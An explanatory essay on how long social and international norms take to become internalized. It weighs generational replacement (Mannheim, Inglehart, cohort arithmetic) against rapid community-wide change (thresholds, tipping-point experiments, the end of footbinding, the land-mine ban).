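# How long norms take to be internalized, and what generational turnover does to them

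## What internalization is and how its duration is measured

A norm is a shared standard of what members of a group ought or ought not to do. Some norms last only as long as somebody enforces them. Political scientists call a norm internalized when people take it for granted and follow it without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Hardly anyone now asks whether slavery is useful, though for centuries respectable people did. How long such a change takes matters for restraints that have to hold under pressure, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, and lately for proposals to restrain advanced AI, whose capabilities grow over months and years. Scholars disagree widely about the timing. Some think deep acceptance has to wait for a generation that grew up with the norm, others point to communities that changed within a few years, and a third group doubts that any norm is ever secure.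 They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they are timing different things.

Compliance is behaviour that matches a norm, whatever the reason for it. A smoker who doesn't light up during dinner in a restaurant is complying, but an observer can't tell why from her behaviour alone. The legal scholar Koh (1999) distinguishes four reasons in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* The smoker may have run out of cigarettes, so that her conduct matches the rule by coincidence. She may follow the rule only when it suits her (conformity). She may want to avoid a fine or an argument with the manager, which Koh calls "compliance", a narrower sense than the usual one. Or she may have made the rule part of her own values, which Koh calls obedience and most other writers call internalization.

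A taboo is a strong prohibition under which people feel that even considering the act is wrong. A hospital visitor who caught herself wondering whether she could get away with lighting a cigarette over a newborn's cot, for example, would be ashamed of having wondered. But a smoker may step outside to smoke purely out of habit, without any moral feeling, so people can internalize a norm that never becomes a taboo. A group can also treat an act as taboo in public while some of its members still consider it in private, which makes both internalization and taboo harder to measure.

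A state has no habits or feelings of its own, so saying it has internalized a norm is shorthand for describing its laws, its procedures and the trained reflexes of its officials.

### Three stages

Most later work on this process starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, and argue that a different mechanism drives each stage.

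During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong ideas about proper conduct, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty to protect medics and the wounded. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and they always work against an existing norm. Dunant's circle had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs often deliberately break the existing rules of good behaviour. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences and smashed the windows of government buildings, and the first diner to ask a stranger to put out his cigarette was being rude by the standards of the day.

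If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point, the level of support beyond which adoption spreads largely by itself. The rapid spread that follows is called the norm cascade. During the cascade, the norm spreads through socialization. Governments that have adopted it praise, shame and sometimes sanction the others, which then adopt it because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, or a good opinion of themselves. Many do so even though no domestic movement is asking for it.

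Internalization comes at the far end of the cascade, and habit and professional training do most of the work. Medical schools teach doctors to value life and armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals, and over time the graduates of such training staff the agencies that make policy. At this point conformity is close to automatic. (Whether it deserves to be called a final stage is something later critics dispute.)

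Finnemore and Sikkink observed that norms rarely tip before about one-third of the states in the system have adopted them. They called this figure a tentative hypothesis, though people quote it with more confidence. They added that some states count for more than others, and conceded that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. Scholars noticed the one-third pattern afterwards in a small number of successful cases, so it would be risky to use it as a forecast.

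### Age, period and cohort

The actors in the three-stage model are states, but the dispute about generations concerns people, and describing it requires some terms from survey research. A birth cohort is a set of people born in the same span of years. Suppose surveys find far less tolerance for indoor smoking than they did thirty years earlier. An age effect would mean people grow less tolerant as they get older, perhaps because they have children. A period effect would mean something in those years, such as a ban or alarming news about second-hand smoke, made people of all ages less tolerant. A cohort effect would mean people who grew up with smoke-free restaurants reached adulthood with different views and kept them.

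One survey cannot separate these. In YouGov's *Voting Rights* (2025), a poll of 1,102 US adult citizens, 98% of people aged 65 and over said that women should be allowed to vote in national elections, against 91% of those aged 30 to 44. Support for women's suffrage may grow with age, or people born in the 1980s and early 1990s may be less supportive throughout their lives. But the same age group was also the least likely to say that men should be allowed to vote (93%), which suggests careless answers or a general negativity about voting more than a particular view about women.

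Repeating the survey for decades helps less than one would hope, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Write support as a sum of three straight-line trends:

support = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Age minus calendar year plus birth year is always zero, so adding any number to the age effect a and the birth-year effect c, and subtracting it from the calendar-year effect p, leaves the predictions exactly the same. For example, if support rises one point with each year of age and nothing else matters, the data look the same as if everyone became one point more supportive each calendar year and each later birth year started one point lower. No amount of data can show which explanation is true, so researchers have to bring in an outside assumption or look for breaks in the trend, such as a jump at all ages in the year of a smoking ban.

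It is easier to measure how much of a change took place within cohorts. Repeated surveys can directly track within-cohort change, which is how the average view of people born in the same years shifts as they live through events. Much of the remaining change is cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views enter the population.

### When the clock starts and stops

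Finnemore and Sikkink illustrated their model with women's suffrage, the case with the best dates. They counted from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in New York State. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, over eighty years later, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The rate rose roughly tenfold, from one country every four years before the 1930 tipping point to more than two a year after it. The choice of 1930 rests on *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which analysed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that domestic politics mattered less, and international links more, as the century went on.

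The women's suffrage norm could be said to have taken twenty, eighty or a hundred years, depending on which events mark the start and finish. The international campaign began only in 1904, when activists founded the International Women's Suffrage Association. The UN General Assembly adopted the first worldwide treaty in December 1952, and it entered into force in 1954, according to Aura-Odhiambo's *Convention on the Political Rights of Women*. Measuring from that treaty therefore means starting more than twenty years after the tipping point. For the finish, Pew Research Center's *Key facts about women's suffrage around the world* reports that 129 of 198 countries and territories had granted women a national vote by 1960, and that Kuwait, among the last, did so in 2005.

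| Clock starts | Years to the tipping point (1930) | Years to a clear majority of countries (1960) | Years to Kuwait (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seneca Falls, 1848 | 82 | 112 | 157 |
| International campaign, 1904 | 26 | 56 | 101 |
| Tipping point, 1930 | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| First worldwide treaty, 1952 | already past | 8 | 53 |

These figures range from 8 to 157 years for one norm, and each is defensible. In *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, Paxton, Hughes and Green (2006) extended the count further, to the first woman in parliament and then to women holding 10, 20 and 30 percent of the seats.

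The date of the tipping point is also uncertain, because it depends on which places and which voting rights are counted. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, where Finnemore and Sikkink count twenty states. Pew Research Center finds at least twenty before the United States joined them in 1920, about half of which first enfranchised women under Russian or Soviet control or soon after leaving it. Counting such places as states moves the date a decade earlier. Counting only universal voting rights moves it later. According to Our World in Data's *Women have made major advances in politics*, women could vote in only one country in six when the Second World War began, so the share was still some years from reaching a third.

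Adoption dates are also a doubtful measure of when people came to believe in a norm. Teele finds that in 28% of the countries that enfranchised women, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. In the largest group, where some men could already vote, she argues that politicians enfranchised women when they faced competition and expected women to support their party. A law passed for that reason is at most compliance with an international norm. The dates in the table record when governments changed the rules, and if people internalized the norm, they did so on a different schedule.

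### Signs of internalization

Researchers can't observe internalization directly, so they look for signs of it. The earliest sign is that people who break the norm feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States explaining why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do without an emerging norm against them. A smoker who says "just this one, it's raining" is responding to a norm in the same way. An excuse proves that a norm exists and that the speaker knows it, but not that she believes in it, since making an excuse takes little effort. Excuses also become less useful as a sign when the norm gets stronger, because fewer people break it.

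Later, the forbidden option stops coming up. Nobody at the table suggests a cigarette, and nobody notices its absence. Finnemore and Sikkink found an example in their own profession. The journal that published their article had printed one piece on gender in its first fifty years. It had not occurred to authors to submit such work, and Finnemore and Sikkink did not suspect censorship.

Silence is poor evidence, though, because people also keep quiet for other reasons, such as fear, boredom or a lack of occasion. Silence can also end. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote in 1998 that few people still discussed whether women should be allowed to vote. In the autumn of 2025, the political scientists Djupe and Walker (2025), in *The Coming Battle Over Women's Suffrage*, surveyed about 3,300 American adults. They explained what the 19th Amendment does and found that 22.6% favoured repealing it, while 20.5%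 liked the idea of one vote per household. A year later, the pastor Doug Wilson renewed his call for repeal, as IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth's Pastor Mentor Tells BBC He Wants To End 19th Amendment* (2026) reports.

When YouGov asked that August whether women should or should not be allowed to vote, only 3% were opposed. Support for women's suffrage cannot have fallen by twenty points in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from the wording and the samples. Statements that invite agreement tend to get some from respondents who have barely thought about them, and a man may like household voting without noticing that it would take away his wife's vote. The two polls do show that the end of public debate is a poor endpoint for measuring how long internalization takes, since a debate that seemed over in 1998 has returned.

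The most demanding sign of internalization is that people follow a norm even when they would gain by breaking it. Koh looks for people who keep to a rule with no witnesses around. Suppose the smoker is alone in a restaurant after closing time, with a packet in her pocket and heavy rain outside. If she still goes out to smoke, the norm is the reason. But such moments are rare, and outsiders seldom know enough about what a person stands to gain or lose to recognize one. The smoker, for example, may have gone out because she noticed a smoke detector. A temptation of this kind arose in American politics in 2016, when the analyst Nate Silver posted figures showing that Donald Trump would win the presidency if only men voted, and a hashtag for repealing the 19th Amendment spread among some of his supporters. Repeal did not follow, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because undoing an amendment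 takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which would have stopped even people with no scruples.

### Norms that failed and norms nobody tested

Two biases affect nearly all estimates of how long norms take. One is survivorship bias, because people time only the norms that succeeded. Many of the campaigners for women's suffrage also fought for temperance, with comparable energy and organization, but the temperance campaign never reached a tipping point, so it has no duration to include in the average. Suppose that five of ten campaigns succeed, after 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 years, and the other five are still trying after a century. The successes average 52 years, but a campaigner who is just starting and doesn't know which group she will be in has only an even chance of winning within 80.

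Event-history methods, which Paxton and colleagues used on more than 150 countries, can include countries that have not yet reached a milestone. This corrects for slow countries within one norm's history, but not for the choice of norm. Scholars mostly choose suffrage or abolition because they know those causes succeeded. Hindsight also affects the starting date, but there it makes the process look longer rather than shorter. Historians remember Seneca Falls because the cause eventually won, and they can nearly always find an earlier pioneer for a successful norm.

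The other bias is that an untested norm can look like an internalized one. Non-smokers in a dining room comply perfectly with a smoking ban, whatever they think of it. Our World in Data finds no country today that formally discriminates between men and women in the right to vote, but in six countries and territories, including Qatar and Saudi Arabia, neither sex has that right, so the lack of discrimination there doesn't show whether anyone accepts women as voters. In Afghanistan, the norm was tested. The country enfranchised women soon after independence in 1919, ahead of most of the world, but over the following century, as governments rose and fell, Afghan women lost the right and formally regained it several times. A researcher who stopped measuring at adoption would have counted Afghanistan as a quick success.

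## The case that deep acceptance waits for a new generation

A government can change its election law in a day, but it can't give its adult citizens a different upbringing. Several sociologists and political scientists have concluded that deep convictions therefore spread through a population at roughly the speed at which older people die and younger ones take their places. (The physicist Max Planck said much the same about scientists.) Their argument runs as follows:

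1. People form lasting dispositions by early adulthood, largely from what they live through themselves.
2. Adults seldom revise those dispositions afterwards.
3. The average view in a population changes only if its members change their minds or if its membership changes.
4. Lasting change therefore comes mainly from changes in membership.

A population's attitude toward a norm can change only if people change their minds or the population's membership changes. The dispute is about how early people's dispositions set and how hard they are to change later. Concluding that internalization takes a new generation also requires a reason why growing up under a norm differs from accepting it as an adult. Without one, the evidence might show only that a population came to support the norm, which it could do without taking the norm for granted.

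### Growing up under a norm

The sociologist Karl Mannheim offered such a reason in *The Problem of Generations* (1952), an essay first published in German in the late 1920s. He imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows it. Once such a society had settled on a basic attitude, it would probably keep it. In real societies, new people keep meeting the culture for the first time, which Mannheim called "fresh contact". A peasant who moves to the city also makes fresh contact, but unlike a newborn, he brings old habits with him.

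Mannheim thought people are bound by what they learn from their own experience, and hardly at all by memories they take over from others. Their earliest impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and they interpret everything later in relation to it. Even someone who spends his life rebelling against his upbringing organizes his thoughts around it.

A woman who remembers restaurants full of smoke may warmly support the smoking ban, but she knows it as a decision that campaigners argued for and could have lost. In Mannheim's terms, she is still fighting an adversary that may not exist for her daughter, who picked up smoke-free restaurants much as she picked up her accent. Mannheim observed that people pass on whatever works smoothly without noticing, and deliberately teach only what has become a problem. Small children, though, absorb even contested matters as plain facts. A rule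 that divided the parents can therefore seem ordinary to their children, and the daughter can internalize the ban in a way that her mother can't quite manage.

This psychology is plausible, though Mannheim had little evidence for it beyond observation. It also has an awkward implication, because if only first-hand experience binds people, the daughter takes the ban for granted but has no memory of her own of why anyone wanted it.

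### The formative years

Mannheim thought people begin to question things independently at about 17. He cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's claim that a person's spoken language and dialect stop changing after 25, and took this as an outward sign that the person's basic outlook was also fixed by then. Later researchers settled on nearly the same age range. *How are an individual’s political values formed?* (2026) gives the "impressionable years" as 18 to 25.

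In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin tested this idea by comparing two hypotheses. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops steeply and stays low for life. Under the increasing-persistence hypothesis, people grow gradually more resistant as they age. If openness drops steeply, a 35-year-old is about as settled as a 70-year-old, and acceptance of a new norm has to wait for people who are now in their teens. If it declines gradually, campaigners can still win over many people in their thirties and forties.

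Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1956 and 1980, and they found reasonable support for the impressionable-years hypothesis. Other panel studies point the same way, at least for the young: Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults’ Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders*, a post by a psychology textbook author, reports that attitudes tend to change more between the ages of 15 and 25 than between 55 and 65. (Some researchers have found that people become easier to persuade again late in life, which neither hypothesis allows for.)

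These results could also arise because young adults, who are leaving home, starting work and voting for the first time, run into more that might change their minds. If exposure fully explained the results, a 50-year-old who went through as much upheaval would change as much. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, tested this explanation using Watergate, the scandal that drove President Nixon from office in 1974, which allowed a comparison of age groups with the same exposure. The results supported the impressionable-years thesis. Watergate is a single event in one country, and changing one's mind about a scandal is different from changing one's mind about a prohibition, but the result makes the exposure explanation less likely.

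Finnemore and Sikkink's emphasis on professional training fits these ages fairly well, since most medical students and army recruits are in their formative years or just past them.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Mannheim wrote about the inner life of generations, while the demographer Norman Ryder was more interested in counting them. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, an essay from 1965, Ryder (1985) used the term "demographic metabolism" for the way a society persists while its members die and new birth cohorts arrive. He argued that the arrival of new people makes up for individuals' limited flexibility. A society of immortals, he wrote, "would resemble a stagnant pond" (quoted in Lutz 2012, *Demographic Metabolism*).

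Ryder's essay contains no tables, but the idea leads directly to a formula. If nobody changes their mind and the number of adults stays constant, then

yearly change in support = share of adults replaced × (support among entrants − support among leavers)

Suppose adult life lasts sixty years, so each year one adult in sixty dies and a new adult takes their place. Suppose also that 30% of existing adults support a new norm, 90% of new adults do, and nobody changes their mind. Support then rises by 1/60 of the 60-point gap each year, which is one percentage point. It reaches 50% after twenty years and levels off at 90% after sixty, when the last of the original adults has died.

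| Case | Adults replaced each year | Support among entrants | Support among leavers | Points gained per year | Years from 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 60 | 90% | 30% | 1.0 | 30 |
| Smaller gap | 1 in 60 | 70% | 30% | 0.67 | 45 |
| Longer adult lives | 1 in 75 | 90% | 30% | 0.8 | about 38 |
| Smaller gap and longer lives | 1 in 75 | 70% | 30% | 0.53 | about 56 |
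| Divided young | 1 in 60 | 50% | 30% | 0.33 | never |

As the last row shows, replacement can't raise a population's support for a norm above the level among its young, and the young may not agree with each other. Mannheim described how young Germans after 1800 lived through the same upheavals but split into romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists. The young don't always favor change, either. Mannheim found the old liberals of his own day more progressive than many of the student associations. When people entering the population support a norm less than those leaving it, the same formula gives a yearly loss of support.

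Ageing populations slow the process down. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher, had already reasoned that longer lives would slow progress, because the old would hold it back for longer. According to IMF's *The Future of Aging* (2020), people over 65 made up 5% of the world's population in 1950 and 9% in 2020, and forecasters expect 23% by 2100. Longer life is only part of the reason. Falling birth rates also mean that fewer young adults enter than old ones leave, and the formula then needs two terms:

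yearly change ≈ entry rate × (entrants' support − average support) + exit rate × (average support − leavers' support)

Suppose one adult in sixty still dies each year, but only one new adult enters for every eighty already there. At first, the people who die are as supportive as everyone else, so their deaths don't change the average. Only the new adults raise support, by about three-quarters of a percentage point a year instead of the earlier full point.

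Everything above measures support for a norm, and taking the norm for granted may take longer. Suppose a country bans smoking in restaurants, and everyone who was under 18 at the time or born later accepts the ban without question. These people start becoming adults immediately and make up half of all adults after 30 years. But if only people born after the ban take it fully for granted, the first of them become adults after 18 years, and they make up half of all adults after 48 years. Mannheim's remarks about small children suggest a figure between the two.

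Mannheim pointed out that young people in Prussia and China around 1800 were the same age but had no formative experience in common. Deep acceptance of a worldwide norm therefore requires a separate new generation in each country, counting from when the norm begins to affect people's lives there.

### A forecast from 1971

The best evidence for the replacement view is a prediction that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart made in 1971 and checked 35 years later. Surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had asked people to choose the most important goals for their country. Inglehart called people materialists if they chose goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order, and post-materialists if they chose free speech and more say in government decisions. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged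 65 and over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

Inglehart explained the difference with two hypotheses, which *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) restates. The scarcity hypothesis is that people most value whatever they are short of, so those who feel safe and well fed start to care more about freedom and self-expression. The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values reflect conditions before they reached adulthood, and that these values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Parents try to hand on their own values, but Inglehart (2007) noted that a child's first-hand experience may conflict with them. Together, the hypotheses imply a delay between prosperity and the change in values, because the first people to grow up in prosperity reach voting age fifteen or twenty years after it begins.

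The obvious objection in 1971 was that the young would become materialists as they got older, so society as a whole would not change. If Inglehart was right, postmaterialists would become about as numerous as materialists over the four decades after 1970, as the older cohorts died.

Materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. Inglehart also followed each birth cohort through the surveys. Every cohort became more materialist when the economy did badly, particularly when inflation was high, and moved back when the economy recovered. Over the whole period, however, the cohorts did not become more materialist with age, and most ended up slightly less so.

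Few theories in social science have passed a test like this, in which the prediction was published decades before the result. Inglehart expected a flat line for each cohort, but the line would also be flat if people grew more materialist with age while changing conditions pushed all ages equally the other way, and the data alone can't rule that out. The surveys also measured only broad priorities. Someone who ranks free speech above stable prices may still think of censorship as an option, so the forecast supports the claim that values set early more than the claim about taking norms for granted.

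The change also slowed, as the formula implies it must when entrants and leavers become more alike. By 2006 the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts was less than half its size in 1970. All four post-war cohorts were about equally post-materialist, with the two youngest, if anything, slightly less so than the two before them. Inglehart blamed rising inequality, cuts to the welfare state and youth unemployment. He expected the shift to end once the last pre-war cohorts had died, unless people's sense of security started rising again.

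### Changes that are too fast

If generational replacement is the main cause of change, surveys should show that birth cohorts differ and keep differing as they age. Economic or political shocks should shift everyone's views only temporarily, and the trend should be slow enough to project decades ahead. Lutz makes such projections, confidently for education, because few people's level of education changes in middle age, and more tentatively for whether people feel European as well as French or German.

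The formula also shows how fast turnover alone can raise support. Even if every entrant supported a norm and every leaver opposed it, replacing one adult in sixty each year would raise support by only 1.7 points a year, or about 17 points a decade. With the 60-point gap in the starting example, the limit is 10 points a decade. When support rises much faster than that, many adults must be changing their minds.

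Older people sometimes change their views too. Macmillan Learning, which favours the generational explanation overall, also notes that over the past half-century most people of every age became more accepting of same-sex marriage. A recession could explain a temporary shift in all cohorts, but this one lasted. Inglehart himself came to treat norms about gender equality and sexual orientation separately, describing them in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2018) as having a "distinctive trajectory". Mannheim had earlier suggested that when a society changes quickly, older people become more receptive to the young, and may in some matters adapt more easily than the generation in between. Lutz also allows for events that change all cohorts at once, and doubts that a society of immortals would have to stagnate.

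Generational replacement also can't explain how a norm starts. The men who first gave women the vote had grown up in countries where women didn't vote, and most had long been adults. Some acted out of party interest, as Teele argues, but somebody raised under the old rule has to adopt the new one before any child can grow up with it.

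## The case that whole communities can change within years

Sometimes nearly everyone raised under an old rule drops it at once. One Sunday morning in September 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right. They had learned to drive on the left, but the change did not have to wait for a new generation of drivers. Each driver had kept left because the others did, so once they could expect each other to keep right, they had little reason to stay on the left.

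Some scholars think many weightier norms also depend on what people expect of each other. If they are right, cohort replacement doesn't determine how fast norms change, because behaviour can change as fast as expectations do, even if hardly anyone has changed their private opinion.

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students about the cutting of girls' genitals, which families there considered necessary for marriage. Of the women, 60% wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to have it done to their own daughters, so at least a quarter were in both groups. "No one dares to be the first to abandon it," the survey's author wrote. The sample was small, but such answers are hard to explain if people follow norms only because they believe in them.

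### Thresholds and hidden opinions

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), explains how people who are waiting for each other to act can suddenly all act. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. It depends on what she stands to gain and lose, so it is not the same as her opinion. For example, a teacher with a secure job may join a strike sooner than an angrier colleague without one.

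In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody is willing to be second. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

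More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, one person in 100 has joined and only one has a threshold of 1 or lower, so it stops immediately.

Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people believe from what a group does. Two countries with almost identical opinions could abandon a practice fifty years apart, and a survey of average opinion wouldn't reveal which was close to changing. His example is unusually sensitive to small changes because each person's threshold, the number of others who must act first, is exactly one higher than the last person's. In a crowd with several people at most thresholds, replacing one person would rarely change the outcome. The model also takes thresholds as given, so it explains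 how a change spreads better than why it begins.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why observers rarely see such changes coming. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. If enough people do this, everyone overestimates the support for the existing order, including those who secretly dislike it. A few open dissenters can then make it safer for others to speak, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. However, hidden opinions are easy to invoke after the event, because people then have good reasons to say they never believed in the old order.

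The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to social norms in the United States. He argued that norms are often more fragile than they look, because many people who comply with them are only weakly attached to them. Finnemore and Sikkink borrowed his term "norm cascade" and applied it to states.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

Tipping points are hard to establish from history because nobody can rerun a campaign with slightly fewer campaigners. Centola, Becker and colleagues came close to doing this on a small scale in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a photograph of a face, and software repeatedly paired players at random and had both type a name for it. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points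 in social convention* (2018), players earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They saw only their partners' answers and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, and kept typing it whatever happened. In five groups, they made up less than a quarter of the players and the old name survived. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the players, and at least 72% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

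A quarter can beat three-quarters because players respond to their own recent encounters, and chance gives some of them unusual runs. The researchers could predict about 80% of choices by assuming that players type whichever name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters. If a quarter of the answers a player meets come from confederates, she sees the new name three times in twelve on average. But at any moment about one player in 70 will have seen it at least seven times and will switch. Her partners then meet the new name a little more often, so more of them switch too. With 15% confederates, only about one player in 1,500 has such a run, and she will probably switch back before anyone follows her. (The few converts in the failed groups did go back to the old name.)

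Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their simulations, players who remember the last 100 encounters switch to the new name only when the minority promoting it reaches about 40%. If players like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist but weak evidence about moral norms. Players had no reason to care whether the face was called Mary, and their convention was minutes old. The confederates also risked nothing by dissenting, whereas a family that broke with its neighbours over a daughter's marriage could lose a great deal. Players who adopted the new name had only complied with a new convention, and would presumably have changed back if paid another 10 cents to do so.

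### How footbinding ended

Footbinding was a far more serious convention than those formed in a naming game. For most of a thousand years, Chinese families bent the smaller toes of girls aged about six to eight under the sole and bandaged the foot tightly, so that it stayed about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died from it. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the place. Families said a girl needed bound feet to marry properly.

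The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847, but achieved little. In 1874, missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started a national society aimed at the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese-led society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe girls rather than all women, since many women with bound feet were still alive in 1919.

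Mackie uses a diagram to explain why the pledge worked when the edicts had not, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Let x be the share of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose a daughter's prospects are worth

- 4x if her family binds her feet
- 12x − 3 if it leaves them natural

As more families stop binding, the payoff from binding rises a little, because bound feet stand out more, and the payoff from natural feet rises a lot, because more families will accept a bride who has them. When everyone else binds, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −3. If a quarter of families stop together, their payoff is 0, the same as when everyone bound, and it rises with each new recruit. Other families still do better by binding until 37.5% of families have stopped, which is the tipping point. Until then, a member of the group could also gain by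 secretly binding her daughter's feet, but members had pledged publicly not to, and breaking the pledge would have dishonoured the family.

The societies also publicized the harm of footbinding and told people that the rest of the world did not practice it. Suppose this lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises the value of natural feet by 1. The tipping point then drops to 12.5%. Since a quarter of families have already pledged, all the others now have a reason to follow.

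Parents in Tinghsien decided whether to bind a six-year-old's feet, and most of those who chose not to had grown up under the old norm. A survey of women's feet there in 1930 could still have been mistaken for evidence of generational change, because it would have found bound feet among the old and natural feet among the young.

It is less certain that the pledges deserve the credit. The anthropologist Hill Gates objected, as Mackie acknowledges in a footnote, that the women she surveyed rarely remembered any propaganda against footbinding. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) drew on interviews with more than 7,500 elderly women from inland China, mostly from the countryside, and found that girls who had heard of official bans were no less likely to have bound feet. Many families unbound a girl's feet to avoid a fine and bound them again later. Across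 eleven provinces, girls who made handicrafts for sale were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have bound feet; in Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips suggest that footbinding ended when railways and better roads brought in factory thread so cheap that spinning at home no longer paid. The inland decline varied by county and lasted from 1900 to 1950, whereas people in the coastal cities seem to have stopped binding their daughters' feet by about 1920.

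Factors of 1.24 and 1.05 are too small to explain why nearly all families bound their daughters' feet and then none did. Knowing about a government ban is also different from belonging to a pledge society, and the societies were strongest in the cities, where there are no comparable surveys. But another of their findings is harder for Mackie to answer. Bound feet made no significant difference to whom most rural women married, yet women still believed they did when the practice ended. If families stopped while still expecting daughters with unbound feet to marry worse, new expectations about marriage can't be why they stopped.

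Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, has better records. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of adult women with bound feet fell from about 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, a drop of 57 points. Generational turnover alone could not have caused this. Even if one in forty adult women died each year, all of them with bound feet, and every new adult had natural feet, the share would have fallen by only about 38 points. Many grown women must have unbound their feet, which was painful.

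Cheng and colleagues found that before 1905, public campaigns in Taiwan persuaded many parents to stop binding young girls' feet but did not persuade women to unbind their own. More women unbound their feet where sugarcane spread, because cane farming gave them outdoor work. The study also found some support for Mackie's marriage-market explanation. Hoklo women, the majority, were less likely to have bound feet in places with more Hakka, a group that did not practise footbinding and often intermarried with them. In 1915 the authorities banned the practice, and about 63% of the women with bound feet had to unbind them, according to Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024). Adults in Taiwan therefore changed within fifteen years, but some did so for wages and others because the law required it.

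The mutual pledge has been tried independently at least once. In the summer of 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal, unaware of his article, had devised the same pledge to end genital cutting, and that it was spreading to nearby villages. He judged the pledge in Malicounda an unequivocal success, though he was not a neutral observer.

### The land-mine ban

A family that doesn't bind its daughter's feet benefits when other families do the same, but a government that gives up a weapon may get no such benefit. The ban on anti-personnel land mines is therefore a harder test of the claim that whole communities can change within years.

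By May 1997, about 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, close to the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting the ban in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African states. In December, more than 120 governments signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the production, use, storage and transfer of these mines and entered into force in 1999. (Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" it that December.) Support had doubled in seven months, whereas women's suffrage took over eighty years to reach its first twenty states. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against injuring innocent bystanders spread particularly well, and campaigners against mines had graphic photographs of such injuries.

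The Mine Ban Treaty eventually had 166 members (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The United States never joined, but for two decades it came close to complying. It produced no mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the prohibited kind until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

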